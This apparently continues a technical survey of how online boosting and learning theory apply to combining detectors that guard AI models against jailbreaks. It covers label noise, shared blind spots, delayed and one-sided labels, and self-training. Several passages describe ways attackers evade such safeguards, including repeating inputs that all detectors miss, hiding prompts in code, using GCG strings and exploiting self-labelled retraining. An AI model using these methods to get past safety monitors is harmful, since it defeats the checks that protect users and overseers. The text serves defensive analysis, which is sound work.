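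Real label errors are less uniform. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) distinguishes this uniform noise from Massart noise, in which the chance of a flipped label varies from item to item, and notes that experts find some items harder to label than others. If reviewers usually mistake one kind of attack for a harmless request, the rule that best matches their labels lets that attack through, and a booster with low regret would learn to do the same.

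### Label noise and convex losses

Uniform noise can severely reduce the accuracy of AdaBoost and its relatives. Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, studied boosters that choose vote weights by minimizing a convex loss, such as AdaBoost's exponential loss or the logistic loss. They proved that for every such loss, under mild conditions, and every noise rate between 0 and 50%, there is a dataset of four examples that the booster would classify correctly without noise but on which it gets two wrong with noise.

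The next table follows their construction for the logistic loss. All four outputs are harmful. Two detectors score each output between −1 and 1, and a positive score means "harmful".

| Output | Detector A | Detector B | 2.92A + 3.54B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.92 |
| 2 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.03 (wrong) |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.03 (wrong) |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.03 |

Detector A alone is right about all four outputs. But if reviewers flip 10% of the labels, the weights with the lowest average loss are 2.92 for A and 3.54 for B, and the resulting vote misses outputs 2 and 3. To be confident about the outputs with low scores, the vote would need a very large weight on A. That weight would also make the vote extremely confident about output 1, so each copy of output 1 with a flipped label would add a large loss. The booster therefore limits A's weight and relies on B, which helps with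 output 4 but hurts on outputs 2 and 3.

Neither stopping the booster early nor limiting the total vote weight in advance helps. Long and Servedio ran three boosters on 100 artificial datasets with 10% of the labels flipped. The average training error was 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost (which uses the logistic loss), and 27% for MadaBoost (which penalizes bad mistakes less steeply than AdaBoost does).

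The theorem describes a worst case in which the dataset is built for the specific loss and noise rate, so it does not mean that these boosters fail on every noisy dataset. It also concerns batch boosting, so it does not directly apply to AdaBoost.OL, although that algorithm's use of the logistic loss is a reason for caution. The theorem does not cover boost-by-majority because its potential is not convex. Online BBM's mistake bound still does not apply under random flips, because they violate the condition on its weak learners.

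Researchers have tried changing the loss. One alternative is the "unhinged" loss, 1 − z, where z is the vote's score in favour of the given label. It gives the same classifier with or without uniform noise, but Long and Servedio (2021) showed in *The perils of being unhinged* that this classifier can be wrong half the time even on clean data. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) reports experiments that favour BrownBoost, a non-convex algorithm derived from boost-by-majority.

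Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, argue that the failure depends on combining the classifiers in a weighted sum, and that the convex loss is not the cause. Their booster also minimizes a convex loss, but it can build other kinds of model, such as decision trees, and with those it learns the best predictor on the same data at any noise level below 50%. When it builds a weighted sum, it can fail as before. Their argument about the cause is convincing, but it offers little help for a system that combines detectors by weighted vote. Long and Servedio had already pointed to earlier boosters that tolerate random noise by arranging the classifiers in a branching program, where each classifier's output determines which classifier comes next.

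Mazuelas and Álvarez (2025), in *Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees*, keep the weighted vote but limit its score on every input, so that no mislabelled example can have a very large loss. Their guarantee covers any pattern of wrong labels, including deliberate flips, but the extra error it allows grows with the share of wrong labels. It also assumes the inputs come from one fixed distribution.

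### Fewer examples, but a fixed distribution

The batch version of Brukhim and colleagues' agnostic boosting method needs on the order of 1/(γ⁴ε⁶) examples to come within ε of the best rule's error. With γ = 0.1 and ε = 1%, that is 10¹⁶ examples, ignoring constant factors and a factor for the complexity of the rules. A 2024 method by Ghai and Singh reduced this to about 10⁹.

*Revisiting Agnostic Boosting* (da Cunha, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of examples needed to about 10⁶, or 1/(γ²ε²), which is the minimum up to logarithmic factors. When a perfect rule exists, about 10⁴ examples are enough. The paper's method runs a version of AdaBoost on every possible relabelling of the training set, filters the resulting classifiers, and tests the remaining ones on separate data. The number of relabellings doubles with each additional example, so the method is far too slow to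 use.

The algorithm in Da Cunha, Høgsgaard and Paudice (2026), *Sample-Near-Optimal Agnostic Boosting with Improved Running Time*, needs about as few examples, and its running time is polynomial in the number of examples with everything else fixed. But when γ = 0.1, the exponent in the running-time bound is at least of order 400, so this is a theoretical advance, not yet a practical method. Both results assume that the training examples and future inputs are drawn independently from the same unknown distribution. They allow for labels that no rule can match, but not for attackers who change what they send.

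## Which assumption breaks when attackers change their inputs?

Online BBM's mistake bound allows for attackers who change what they send, because its proof makes no assumption about where the outputs come from. The proof would still be valid if the traffic changed completely after output 500,000.

Changing the inputs can break only the weak-learning condition, which limits each learner to (1/2 − γ)T + S mistakes on the T examples it receives. If a new attack makes the learners exceed that limit, the theorem no longer bounds the mistakes of the vote.

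Even a partial loss of the edge greatly weakens the guarantee. With 921 learners, the bound on the booster's error rate is 1% at an edge of 0.1, 32% at 0.05 and 83% at 0.02, excluding the extra errors allowed at startup. These figures also assume that the booster is given the reduced edge value.

### No learner has an edge on every sequence

Taken literally, the weak-learning condition covers any sequence of examples. No algorithm can meet it, because every learner can only guess when the labels are random, as Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. On 10,000 random labels, any learner makes about 5,000 mistakes, with a standard deviation of 50, but with γ = 0.1 and S = 100 the condition allows only 4,100.

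A real attacker can't toss a coin to decide whether a request is harmful, so this example does not settle the question. Beygelzimer and colleagues justify their condition for a narrower case, in which the examples come from a data set and some class of rules is both rich and learnable online. Rich means that for any collection of the examples, including repeats, some rule in the class errs on at most a fraction 1/2 − 2γ. Learnable online means that some algorithm has low regret against the best rule in the class.

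Batch boosting needs the same richness, but its learner only has to find a good rule for a training set it already has. An attacker can exploit a failure of either property. The phrase "including repeats" matters because it allows a collection to be a single input repeated a thousand times.

A company can detect such a failure from the errors of Noarov and Roth's booster. They tested this on a stream of 3,000 examples in which about 35% of the labels were random bits and the rest followed a noisy linear rule. The booster's error rate stayed well above zero, while there was a shrinking edge for the best rule on the rounds weighted by those errors.

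The version for individual stretches can also reveal a failure that doesn't show up over the full stream, such as a bad week in an otherwise good year. On short stretches, where the proof is too loose to help, a company with a finite list of rules could measure each rule's edge directly.

### Learnable from samples, but not against an adversary

Online learnability can fail even for a very simple class. Suppose each request has a score between 0 and 1 and is harmful exactly when its score reaches some unknown threshold, which the learner has to find. The class of threshold rules is rich enough, since one of them labels every request correctly.

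Learning the threshold is easy if the scores are independent samples from one distribution. The learner stores the highest score labelled harmless and the lowest score labelled harmful, and it can only misclassify scores between them. After 1,000 examples, the next score falls in this gap only if it is closer to the threshold than every earlier score on its side. This has a chance of at most 2 in 1,001. Over 10,000 examples, the learner makes fewer than 20 mistakes on average.

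An adversary that chooses the scores can make the learner wrong every time. *The Dimension of Self-Directed Learning* (2024) gives the construction, in which each score is the midpoint of the range where the threshold could still be.

| Round | Score | Learner's answer | True label | Where the threshold can still be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | harmful | harmless | above 0.5, up to 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | harmless | harmful | above 0.5, up to 0.75 |
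| 3 | 0.625 | harmless | harmful | above 0.5, up to 0.625 |
| 4 | 0.5625 | harmful | harmless | above 0.5625, up to 0.625 |

After 20 rounds the range is about a millionth wide and the learner has made 20 mistakes, yet some threshold still fits every label. Random guessing doesn't give the learner an edge either, because the adversary can toss a coin for the label at each midpoint, which makes any learner wrong half the time.

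The adversary in the table chooses the labels, but an attacker who knows which requests are harmful can also keep causing mistakes when the true threshold is fixed. If the true threshold is 0.6 and the detector has learned 0.7, a request with a score of 0.65 is harmful and gets through. When the detector moves to 0.62, the attacker sends 0.61. The detector can stop these misses by setting its threshold below 0.6, but then it flags harmless requests.

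The Littlestone dimension of a class is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner when some rule in the class labels everything correctly. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*, calculate it exactly for several simple classes. With 79 possible scores, it is 6 for thresholds and 11 for intervals (rules that flag a band of scores). For rules that flag several bands, doubling the number of possible scores adds one mistake for each end of each band, once there are enough scores. If scores can take any value from 0 to 1, the Littlestone dimension of thresholds is infinite.

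Learning from independent samples depends on a different measure, the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. For thresholds it is 1, because no threshold can flag the lower of two scores and pass the higher one. A finite VC dimension is enough for learning from independent samples, but learning against an adversary requires a finite Littlestone dimension (Yu and Blanchard, 2026, *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*).

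The adversary's choice of inputs does more damage than its choice of labels. *Oracle-Efficient Online Classification with Stochastic Inputs and Adversarial Outputs* (Buzaglo and Hazan, 2026) studies the case where the inputs are independent samples but an adversary chooses each label after seeing the input. Its algorithm's regret is of order √(T × VC dimension), ignoring logarithms, which is about 1,000 extra mistakes for thresholds and a million outputs. A real attacker chooses inputs but not labels, so the theory's stronger adversary is less of an exaggeration than it seems.

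The Littlestone dimension, d, also affects the excess loss. *Regret-Oracle Complexity Tradeoffs in Agnostic Online Learning* (Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami, 2026) states that the best possible regret is of order √(Td). The excess loss S is the largest value of the regret minus γT, which is d/(4γ), ignoring constants. With γ = 0.1, a class of dimension 40 gives S = 100, and a class of infinite dimension gives no finite S. The paper adds that the algorithm with the best regret is computationally intractable in general, so a practical learner may do worse.

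Computers store numbers with limited precision, so no class of detectors used in practice has an infinite Littlestone dimension. A score stored in 16 bits has at most 65,536 values, so an adversary can force the best threshold learner to make at most 16 mistakes. But a linear probe with 4,000 weights of 16 bits each is one of up to 2⁶⁴⁰⁰⁰ rules. If a learner always follows the majority of the rules that still fit the labels, each mistake eliminates at least half of those rules, so it makes at most 64,000 mistakes. The true dimension may be far lower, but this bound is too high to be reassuring, and no computer could take a vote among so many rules.

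Adding rules makes a class richer but can make it harder to learn. In the extreme case, a class that fits every possible labelling of an unlimited set of inputs has an infinite Littlestone dimension. Smaller additions raise the dimension by a limited amount. *Closure Properties for Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020) proves that merging two classes of dimensions d₁ and d₂ gives a class of dimension at most d₁ + d₂ + 1. If a company merged its class of dimension 40 with another of dimension 40, the result would have a dimension of at most 81, and S could roughly double.

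### Blind spots that detectors share

The richness assumption fails when every rule in the class is wrong about the same input. For frozen detectors, the guarantee then no longer holds. If all of them label a harmful output harmless, each contributes −1 times its weight to the vote, so the vote can flag the output only if the weights sum to a negative number. But those weights would also flag everything else the detectors unanimously label harmless, which includes most ordinary traffic.

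A frozen detector that misjudges even one input is not a weak learner in the online sense, however accurate it is otherwise, because an attacker can repeat that input and the detector will be wrong each time. With γ = 0.1 and S = 100, the condition allows at most 166.8 mistakes on 167 examples, so the detector violates it the 167th time the input appears.

The next table compares two sets of five frozen detectors. Each detector misses 20% of attacks. In one set, the misses are independent. In the other, all five detectors miss the same 5% of attacks, and their remaining misses are independent.

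| | Independent misses | Shared 5% blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| All five miss | 0.03% | 5.0% |
| At least three miss | 5.8% | 7.9% |
| Average number of random attacks until all five miss one | 3,125 | 20 |

A majority vote performs almost as well on a test set with the blind spot as on one without it, so the test result may not reveal much. But an attacker who finds the blind spot sends only inputs that fall in it, and the miss rate rises to 100%. Using five independent detectors makes inputs that they all miss rare and harder to find, but an attacker who finds one can repeat it with the same result.

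Measurements suggest that similar detectors share blind spots. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested detectors that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action, such as deleting a database. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 actions that the detectors should have blocked. Both missed the same 5.2% of these actions, compared with the roughly 1.1% expected if their misses had been independent.

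Pairing a judge with a set of 174 fixed text-matching rules worked better than pairing two judges. The rules missed 13.4% and one of the judges missed 10.5%, but together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. By Yang's measure, two judges were equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.6 independent detectors, and the rules plus a judge to between 1.8 and 2.1.

A detector's own accuracy did not show how much it would add to other detectors. An extra pack of rules reduced the rule set's miss rate by about a fifth but caught no additional actions that a panel of three judges had missed. Boosting avoids this problem by training each new learner on the earlier ones' mistakes. Differing from the other detectors is not enough either, because the rules missed 52.9% of actions from an area they were not written for.

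Nobody was trying to evade Yang's detectors, and an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) attacked a stack of seven safeguards and found that their failures were also not independent. Much of the overlap in failures arose because some harmful requests were easier than others to get past any safeguard.

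An updating detector can learn from an input it missed, so it won't necessarily miss every repeat. But it can still have a blind spot if a harmful output and a harmless one look identical to every detector in the system. If the two outputs alternate, every rule has an error rate of 50%, and updating or reweighting the detectors can't make them better than random guessing. The company would need a detector that uses information that differs between the two outputs.

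### The cost of each new kind of attack

A detector can have an edge on old attacks and lose it on a new one. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that a well-known frozen guard model caught most plain harmful prompts but only a small minority when an attacker encoded or hid them in computer code. The attacker decides how much of the sequence the new attack makes up, and if it makes up the whole sequence, a detector needs to catch more than half of the examples to have any edge.

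Updating detectors can recover, but they make mistakes while they learn. With S = 100 and γ = 0.1, the startup cost in Beygelzimer and colleagues' theorem is of order

S/γ + 1/γ² = 1,000 + 100 = 1,100 mistakes,

ignoring constants and logarithms. If each new family of attacks makes the learners start again, the cost grows in proportion to the number of families.

| New attack families | Startup mistakes allowed | Share of a million outputs |
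|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,100 | 0.11% |
| 20 | 22,000 | 2.2% |
| 200 | 220,000 | 22% |

These are upper limits, and a real system might make far fewer mistakes. The two-phase construction behind the earlier lower bound forces only about 125 mistakes when S = 100, or 2,500 over 20 families if the learners go back to guessing with each new family.

The table is consistent with the theorem because S has to cover the whole sequence. A learner that makes 100 extra mistakes on each of 20 families has an excess loss of 2,000, not 100. Putting 2,000 into the formula gives 20,100 mistakes, close to the table's figure. If attackers can invent new families without limit, no fixed S is large enough.

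A learner's error limit also depends on how often new families appear. If one appears every 5,000 examples, the extra mistakes raise the limit from 40% to 42%. At one every 1,000 examples, the limit reaches 50%, leaving no guaranteed edge over random guessing.

The booster's filtering brings this point closer. The booster passes on many examples of a new attack, because the learners disagree about it, but few once most learners recognise it. Later learners therefore train mainly on the first examples of each attack family, and new families appear more often in their training examples than in the traffic.

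Any learning method would still make some of these mistakes. Daga and Ramu prove that when two classes of rules apply to separate sets of inputs, and knowing the right rule for one gives no information about the other, their Littlestone dimensions add up. The adversary can force as many mistakes as possible on the first set, then do the same on the second. For thresholds on 1,023 possible scores the dimension is 10, so an adversary with 20 unrelated families can force 200 mistakes. If the same threshold applied to all 20 families, the adversary could force only 10 in total.

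### What updating detectors can recover

The best defense of boosting is that real attacks are related to one another, and that detectors that update can regain an edge quickly. Many jailbreaks put a familiar harmful request into a new form, so a detector may not have to learn from scratch. The drift that Piet and colleagues measured over ten months was slow enough for regular retraining to keep up.

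What a detector learns from old attacks helps more against new attacks that resemble them. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) describes an experiment that removed one type of jailbreak at a time from the training data and then tested the detector on that type. The detector was less likely to catch types that differed more from the rest, although variation in training set size explains part of the difference. The result supports the claim that learning carries over to variations on known attacks, but an attacker who knows this has a reason to look for something unlike them.

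The strongest evidence that updating works comes from a guardrail in commercial use. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that retrains a small detector at Sangfor, a technology company that employs some of the team. When staff confirm a new kind of attack, they give the system at least 30 examples. Language models turn these into about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. The system then retrains the detector, focusing on the kind of error the detector currently makes.

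The detector adapts to a new threat in 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human work. The manual process took 40 to 90 hours. Over two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without further human help. It needed far fewer real examples per threat than the 1,100 mistakes in the calculation above, partly because the language models generate variations that attackers have not yet sent.

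These results don't prove that the weak-learning condition holds. The 15 threats are only the ones somebody noticed, and the detector couldn't regain its edge over random guessing on threats nobody noticed. An attack also keeps working while the system retrains. If attackers sent 100 prompts an hour and the old detector missed them all, 1,600 to 2,400 would get through in the 16 to 24 hours before the update.

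Boosting algorithms have also worked on changing data in experiments. Noarov and Roth tested both versions of their booster on optical-sensor measurements of insects. The test streams included abrupt, gradual and recurring shifts. The version designed for individual stretches of data had lower errors than the basic one on four of the five kinds of shift and about the same errors on the fifth. However, these shifts were not attempts to evade the classifier, as an attacker's changes would be.

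### Total mistakes and a single success

Even if the reply is right and the detectors always regain their edge, the theorem limits only the total number of mistakes. One mistake may be enough for an attacker who wants instructions for a weapon.

The error rate can fall even as the number of successful attacks grows. A learner that makes √T mistakes over T outputs makes 1,000 mistakes in a million outputs (0.1%) and 10,000 in a hundred million (0.01%).

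The difference matters most when some mistakes are irreversible. If each missed attack independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, then 10,000 misses in a million outputs (a 1% error rate) give a 63% chance of at least one disaster. The 22,000 mistakes from the 20 attack families would raise that chance to 89% if all of them were missed attacks. Keeping it below 1% would require no more than about 100 misses in total.

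Plaut and colleagues set this stricter goal, which is to keep the total chance of catastrophe almost as low as it would be if a supervisor made every decision. Ordinary online learning allows any number of mistakes as long as the average regret per round goes to zero. They prove that, in general, a learner that rarely asks the supervisor for help is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case.

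The goal becomes achievable if similar inputs require similar decisions and the supervisor's policy belongs to a class with finite Littlestone dimension. Finite VC dimension is also enough if the adversary can't concentrate its inputs too narrowly. Even then, the learner has to ask for help on some inputs, which online boosting does not do.

A limit on total mistakes is more useful when the harm depends on volume. A spammer who gets 1% of messages through has mostly failed, and cutting that rate to 0.1% prevents most of the remaining harm.

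## What if true labels are late, missing or supplied by the detector itself?

The online boosting theorems assume that the true label arrives immediately after each prediction. In deployment, a reviewer may need days to reach an output, and most outputs are never reviewed. When a label is missing, the easiest substitute is the detector's own prediction.

### Labels that arrive late

If each label arrives only after the detector has handled another 999 outputs, one remedy is to run 1,000 copies of the learning algorithm and use them in turn. Each copy's last label arrives before its next turn, so the copy works as if there were no delay. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) extended this method to varying delays by using any copy that isn't waiting for a label and creating a new one if they all are.

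The copies don't share what they learn, which raises the limit on extra mistakes. The earlier limit for Hedge, with ten detectors and a million outputs, was about 1,070 extra mistakes. With 1,000 copies that handle 1,000 outputs each, the limit is about 34 per copy, or 34,000 in total.

A booster fares worse because its limit allows every copy a fixed number of startup mistakes. In the earlier example with 135 weak learners, the limit was 0.01T + 900 mistakes, so a copy that handles 1,000 outputs may make up to 910. If 1,000 such copies share a million outputs, their combined limit is 910,000 mistakes, which is too high to be a useful guarantee.

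An adversary can make delay hurt Hedge this much by sending each input 1,000 times before moving on to the next, so that the first label arrives when the input is no longer in use. Sending one jailbreak in bulk before reviewers reach it is also an obvious tactic for a real attacker. Joulani and colleagues note that, for a constant delay and full labels, no method beats the copies in the worst case if the original algorithm was optimal. If the inputs come from a fixed distribution, the extra loss from delay is only about the number of labels outstanding, here 1,000. Mesterharm's *On-Line Learning with Delayed Label Feedback* had already given mistake bounds for both settings.

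Some algorithms don't need copies to handle late labels. Quanrud and Khashabi proved in *Online Learning with Adversarial Delays* that standard methods, including the online gradient descent that AdaBoost.OL uses for its vote weights, keep their regret to order √D, where D is the sum of all the delays and an immediate label counts as a delay of one. If every label in a stream of a million takes 1,000 rounds, √D is about 31,600. If only 1% of the labels take that long and the rest arrive at once, it is about 3,300, so a few slow reviews have a limited effect. *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) limits delay's contribution to regret to the same order, √D, for algorithms that observe only the loss of their own choice. These results could cover a booster's vote weights, but the weak learners train on the same late labels and would still have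 to keep their edge over random guessing.

The theorem for the copies also assumes that the delay does not depend on the prediction. In practice it does, because a user whose harmless request was blocked may complain within minutes, while an attacker whose request got through has no reason to report it.

Some labels never arrive. *Delay Complexity Dimension* (Gaikwad, 2026) studies learning when the company stops waiting for labels after a deadline. If labels are equally likely to arrive whatever their value, and 2% arrive in time, the learner needs about 50 times as many examples. Paying for extra labels on randomly chosen examples helps. If 1,000 of a million outputs have labels, another 5,000 raise the effective sample to about 6,000. But if harmless users send most of the complaints, the labels that arrive are biased and can mislead the learner. The paper assumes independent examples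 from one distribution, so its results give no guarantee against attackers.

### Labels only for what the detector flags

Many review teams look only at what the detector flags, so they discover its false positives but not its misses. Learning theorists call this problem apple tasting, after a person who can tell whether an apple is rotten only by tasting it. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives spam filtering as an example in which the labels come from items the filter lets through. Users report spam that reaches the inbox but rarely check the spam folder. For jailbreaks, the labels come mainly from flagged items, because attackers don't report their successes.

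Getting labels only for flagged prompts can lead to many more mistakes, even for a very simple class of rules. Suppose exactly one of infinitely many possible prompts is harmful. A detector that gets every label can allow everything until it misses the attack once, and block that prompt afterward. If it got labels only for flagged prompts, the same strategy would miss the attack every time.

Over a million outputs, the detector could instead allow each prompt 1,000 times and then flag it once to see its label. The attack gets through 1,000 times, and at most 1,000 harmless prompts can appear often enough to be wrongly flagged. The detector therefore makes at most 2,000 mistakes, compared with one. Raman and colleagues prove that, for this class, the number of mistakes has to grow in proportion to the square root of the number of outputs. If every prompt except one were harmful, the detector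 could make at most one mistake by flagging everything until it found the exception.

Random checks work for more general classes. Suppose a learner with full labels would miss at most ten attacks. With one-sided labels, it can flag each output that it would otherwise allow with a small probability p. In a million outputs, this causes up to 1,000,000p false positives. Each kind of miss happens about 1/p times before a check reveals it, which gives about 10/p misses. The best choice of p is about 0.3%, for a total of about 6,300 mistakes. This trade-off explains a bound that Raman and colleagues attribute to David Helmbold and colleagues:

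M₊ + 2√(T·M₋),

where M₊ and M₋ are the most false positives and misses that the learner would make with full labels. One-sided labels leave the cost of false positives unchanged but greatly raise the cost of misses.

A company can also review a random sample of allowed outputs without blocking them, an option the theory leaves out. In this example, reviewing 1% of a million outputs takes up to 10,000 reviews and reduces the expected misses to about 1,000. Reviewing 10% reduces them to about 100.

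The checks should be random because an adversary can exploit a predictable schedule. Chase and Mehalel (2024), in *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, prove that any class learnable with full labels remains learnable with one-sided labels, even without random choices. But if the best rule makes k mistakes over T outputs, a deterministic learner's mistakes can grow as √(kT), compared with k + √T for a randomised learner. For k = 10,000 and T = 1,000,000, that is about 100,000 mistakes compared with 11,000, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

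*Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies learners that choose the order in which they classify a known set of items. A review team could choose the order for a backlog, but not for live traffic. All these results concern learning from a class of rules. A booster would also need every weak learner to keep its edge over random guessing when trained only on the labels the checks reveal.

### Feedback only on the action taken

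With bandit feedback, the learner finds out only how good its own answer was. This limits a detector that has to choose among several types of harm, but not one with two labels, because if "harmful" is wrong, the true label must be "harmless".

*Online Multiclass Boosting with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, Jung and Tewari, 2018) adapts online boost-by-majority to this case. The booster usually announces its preferred label, but with probability ρ it announces a different one at random. It uses the outcomes to estimate the feedback that full labels would have given. The long-run error bound is the same as with full labels, but learning takes longer. With five labels, 300 learners and a million outputs, the recommended ρ is about 7%, and learning adds on the order of 70,000 mistakes, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. If "harmless" is one of the five labels, these random announcements would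 let through about 1.7% of the outputs the booster classifies as harmful.

In their experiments, which repeated and shuffled the data to make longer streams, accuracy varied greatly with the number of possible labels. On a dataset with four labels, the better of their two algorithms reached 98% accuracy, compared with 96% for its full-label counterpart. On a dataset with 26 labels, it reached 66%, compared with 90% for the counterpart.

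Brukhim and Hazan (2020), in *Online Boosting with Bandit Feedback*, cover a different problem, in which the system predicts a number and a convex loss scores it. An example would be a severity rating scored by squared error. For each input, the booster starts from zero and goes through the weak learners in order:

1. It shifts the current prediction slightly at random and asks for the loss at that point.
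2. It turns the answer, which may contain random noise, into an estimate of the direction in which the loss falls.
3. It gives that estimate to the next weak learner as training feedback, and moves the prediction part of the way towards that learner's own output.

The guarantee compares the booster with the best weighted average of the rules in a class, which is a stronger comparator than the best single rule. On five datasets, boosting with 5 to 30 learners reduced the loss by between 1% and 36% relative to a single model given the same number of loss queries.

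The theorem does not limit the number of wrong "harmful" or "harmless" decisions, because that count is not a convex loss. It also requires feedback in every round, but most of a detector's traffic receives none. The feedback must include a separate loss value for every weak learner on every input, so with 30 learners, a reviewer would have to score 30 guesses about the same output. Asking the reviewer for the correct rating would be much easier and would reveal the loss of every guess at once.

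### Ten months of self-labelled jailbreaks

None of these theorems covers a detector that trains on its own answers, but Piet and colleagues show that this kind of training can work. Their dataset, JailbreaksOverTime, contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts from February to December 2023. The benign prompts come from real chatbot conversations. The team made most of the jailbreaks by combining templates from public sites with harmful requests.

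Without retraining, the detector's false negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% in nine months, so the team tried retraining it every week. Each week's detector labelled the new prompts, and the next detector trained on those labels and all the earlier data. Only the first month had human labels, about 2,350 prompts if the data are spread evenly. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the self-trained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 95.8% without retraining. A detector retrained weekly on true labels also caught 99.7%, so human labels after the first month did not improve detection in this case.

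The result depends on the starting data and the training method. The table gives the share of jailbreaks caught.

| Setting | False positive rate | No retraining | Own labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month of initial labels, weekly retraining | 0.1% | 95.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| One week of initial labels, weekly retraining | 1% | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| One week of initial labels, weekly retraining | 0.3% | 95.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |
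| One week of initial labels, monthly retraining | 0.3% | 95.5% | 95.6% | 99.8% |
| One month of initial labels, training only a final layer | 1% | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

With one week of initial labels, self-training did half a percentage point worse than no retraining at a false positive rate of 1%, but better at 0.3%. The team ran the experiment in the first row ten times and the others only once. Even over ten runs, the figure for no retraining was uncertain by about two percentage points, so the loss may be due to chance. The gap between training on the detector's own labels and training on true labels is more consistent, and appears in every row except the first.

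In another experiment, the team tried to save computing time by retraining on only the half of the data about which the detector was least certain. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detection rate fell from 99.8% to 97.8%, about the same as with no retraining. This result is relevant to boosting because a booster also concentrates on examples that are difficult for its learners, which are the ones a detector is most likely to label wrongly.

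The dataset is fairly easy for self-training. The team drew 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks from only 76 templates, sampling ten a day according to users' votes, so much of the drift consists of known templates becoming more or less popular. The study also leaves out attackers who try to evade the detector. An attacker who knew that the detector trained on its own labels could look for prompts it misses and send them in large numbers.

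### How a miss trains the next detector

If a detector labels its own training data, any attack it misses enters the training set as harmless. Boosting can make this worse. Suppose five detectors have equal votes and see 1,000 outputs, 100 of which come from a new attack. Two detectors recognise the attack and three miss it, so the majority vote labels those 100 outputs harmless. Each detector also errs on 90 of the other 900 outputs, but no two err on the same one, so the vote labels all 900 correctly.

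The company now sets the vote weights with AdaBoost's formula, using each detector's error on these outputs. The table compares the true labels with the vote's own labels.

| | Error on true labels | Vote weight | Error on own labels | Vote weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the two that recognise the attack | 9% | 1.157 | 19% | 0.725 |
| Each of the three that miss it | 19% | 0.725 | 9% | 1.157 |
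| Total vote for "harmful" on the attack | | 2.314 | | 1.450 |
| Total vote for "harmless" on the attack | | 2.175 | | 3.470 |

The new weights are enough to catch the attack when they are based on true labels. But if the system uses its own vote as the label, the two detectors that were right appear to be the worst of the five, and the system misses the attack by a wider margin than before.

Reweighting the examples has the same effect on training. AdaBoost gives half the total weight to the latest detector's errors. A detector that recognised the attack makes 190 errors when judged by the vote's labels, and 100 of these are the attack outputs. Their share of the weight rises from 10% to 26%, and AdaBoost trains the next learner to classify them as harmless. With true labels, their share would rise by the same amount after a detector missed the attack, but AdaBoost would train the next learner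 to classify them as harmful.

The company's records would not show the problem, because a booster that uses its own answer as the true label never records a mistake. It appears to satisfy any mistake bound even while every copy of the attack gets through. For the same reason, the errors that could reveal a failed weak-learning condition in Noarov and Roth's method would be misleading.

Self-training worked on JailbreaksOverTime because the detector still recognised most new jailbreaks when they first appeared. But the detector caught only 12% of 1,200 prompts from GCG, a program that searches for strings of text that defeat a model's safety training. Self-training would have added the other prompts, about 1,056, to the training set as harmless.

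Piet and colleagues' second method, active monitoring, gets its labels from the guarded model's behaviour. When a prompt produces a harmful answer, the system extracts the suspected jailbreak and tries it with ten other harmful requests. If the answers cover at least five categories of harm, it labels the prompt a jailbreak. The method caught 59% of the GCG prompts. On the main dataset, it caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, at a false positive rate of 1%. It is less accurate than the self-trained detector, but its labels don't depend on whether that detector recognised the attack.

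### How many labels an update needs

Other systems get their labels from people or from attacks the developers generate. The table compares the labels three systems use to adapt to new attacks.

| System | Labels for new attacks | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Piet and colleagues' self-trained detector | None after the first month | The detector itself |
| *AdaptiveGuard* | 2 to 38 prompts per attack, median 2 | Known jailbreaks |
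| Ming and colleagues' guardrail | At least 30 examples per threat | Staff who confirm the threat |

Ming and colleagues' system looks for new forms of jailbreak and new categories of harm in traffic that its guardrail has screened. Staff confirm each failure before it enters the training data, so that a missed attack is not added unchecked with a harmless label. The team followed the 1.7-billion-parameter guardrail through six updates.

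*DARWIN* (2026) describes a guardrail that trains continuously on attacks from an automated attacker whose methods change over time, so developers don't have to wait for a real attack to get through. The guardrail caught an average of 95.0% of harmful inputs across nine benchmarks, but this kind of training helps most if real attackers use similar methods.

Of the systems that use outside labels, *AdaptiveGuard* needs the fewest. It is a small classifier that measures how far a prompt lies from its training data and updates itself on prompts that seem unfamiliar. The team tested it on ten types of jailbreak, with about 50 prompts of each type for updates and 50 for testing. Training on one prompt at a time, it reached its best detection rate after a median of two prompts, though the slowest attack took 38. In another test, a single detector learned all ten attacks in sequence and caught every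 test prompt of each type after training on that type.

These numbers understate the labelling work a deployment would need. Every update prompt was a jailbreak the researchers had made, so the label "harmful" was always correct. Unfamiliar prompts in real use may be harmless, so somebody would have to check them. In a separate test, the filter for unfamiliar prompts also flagged about 33 of 954 ordinary prompts.

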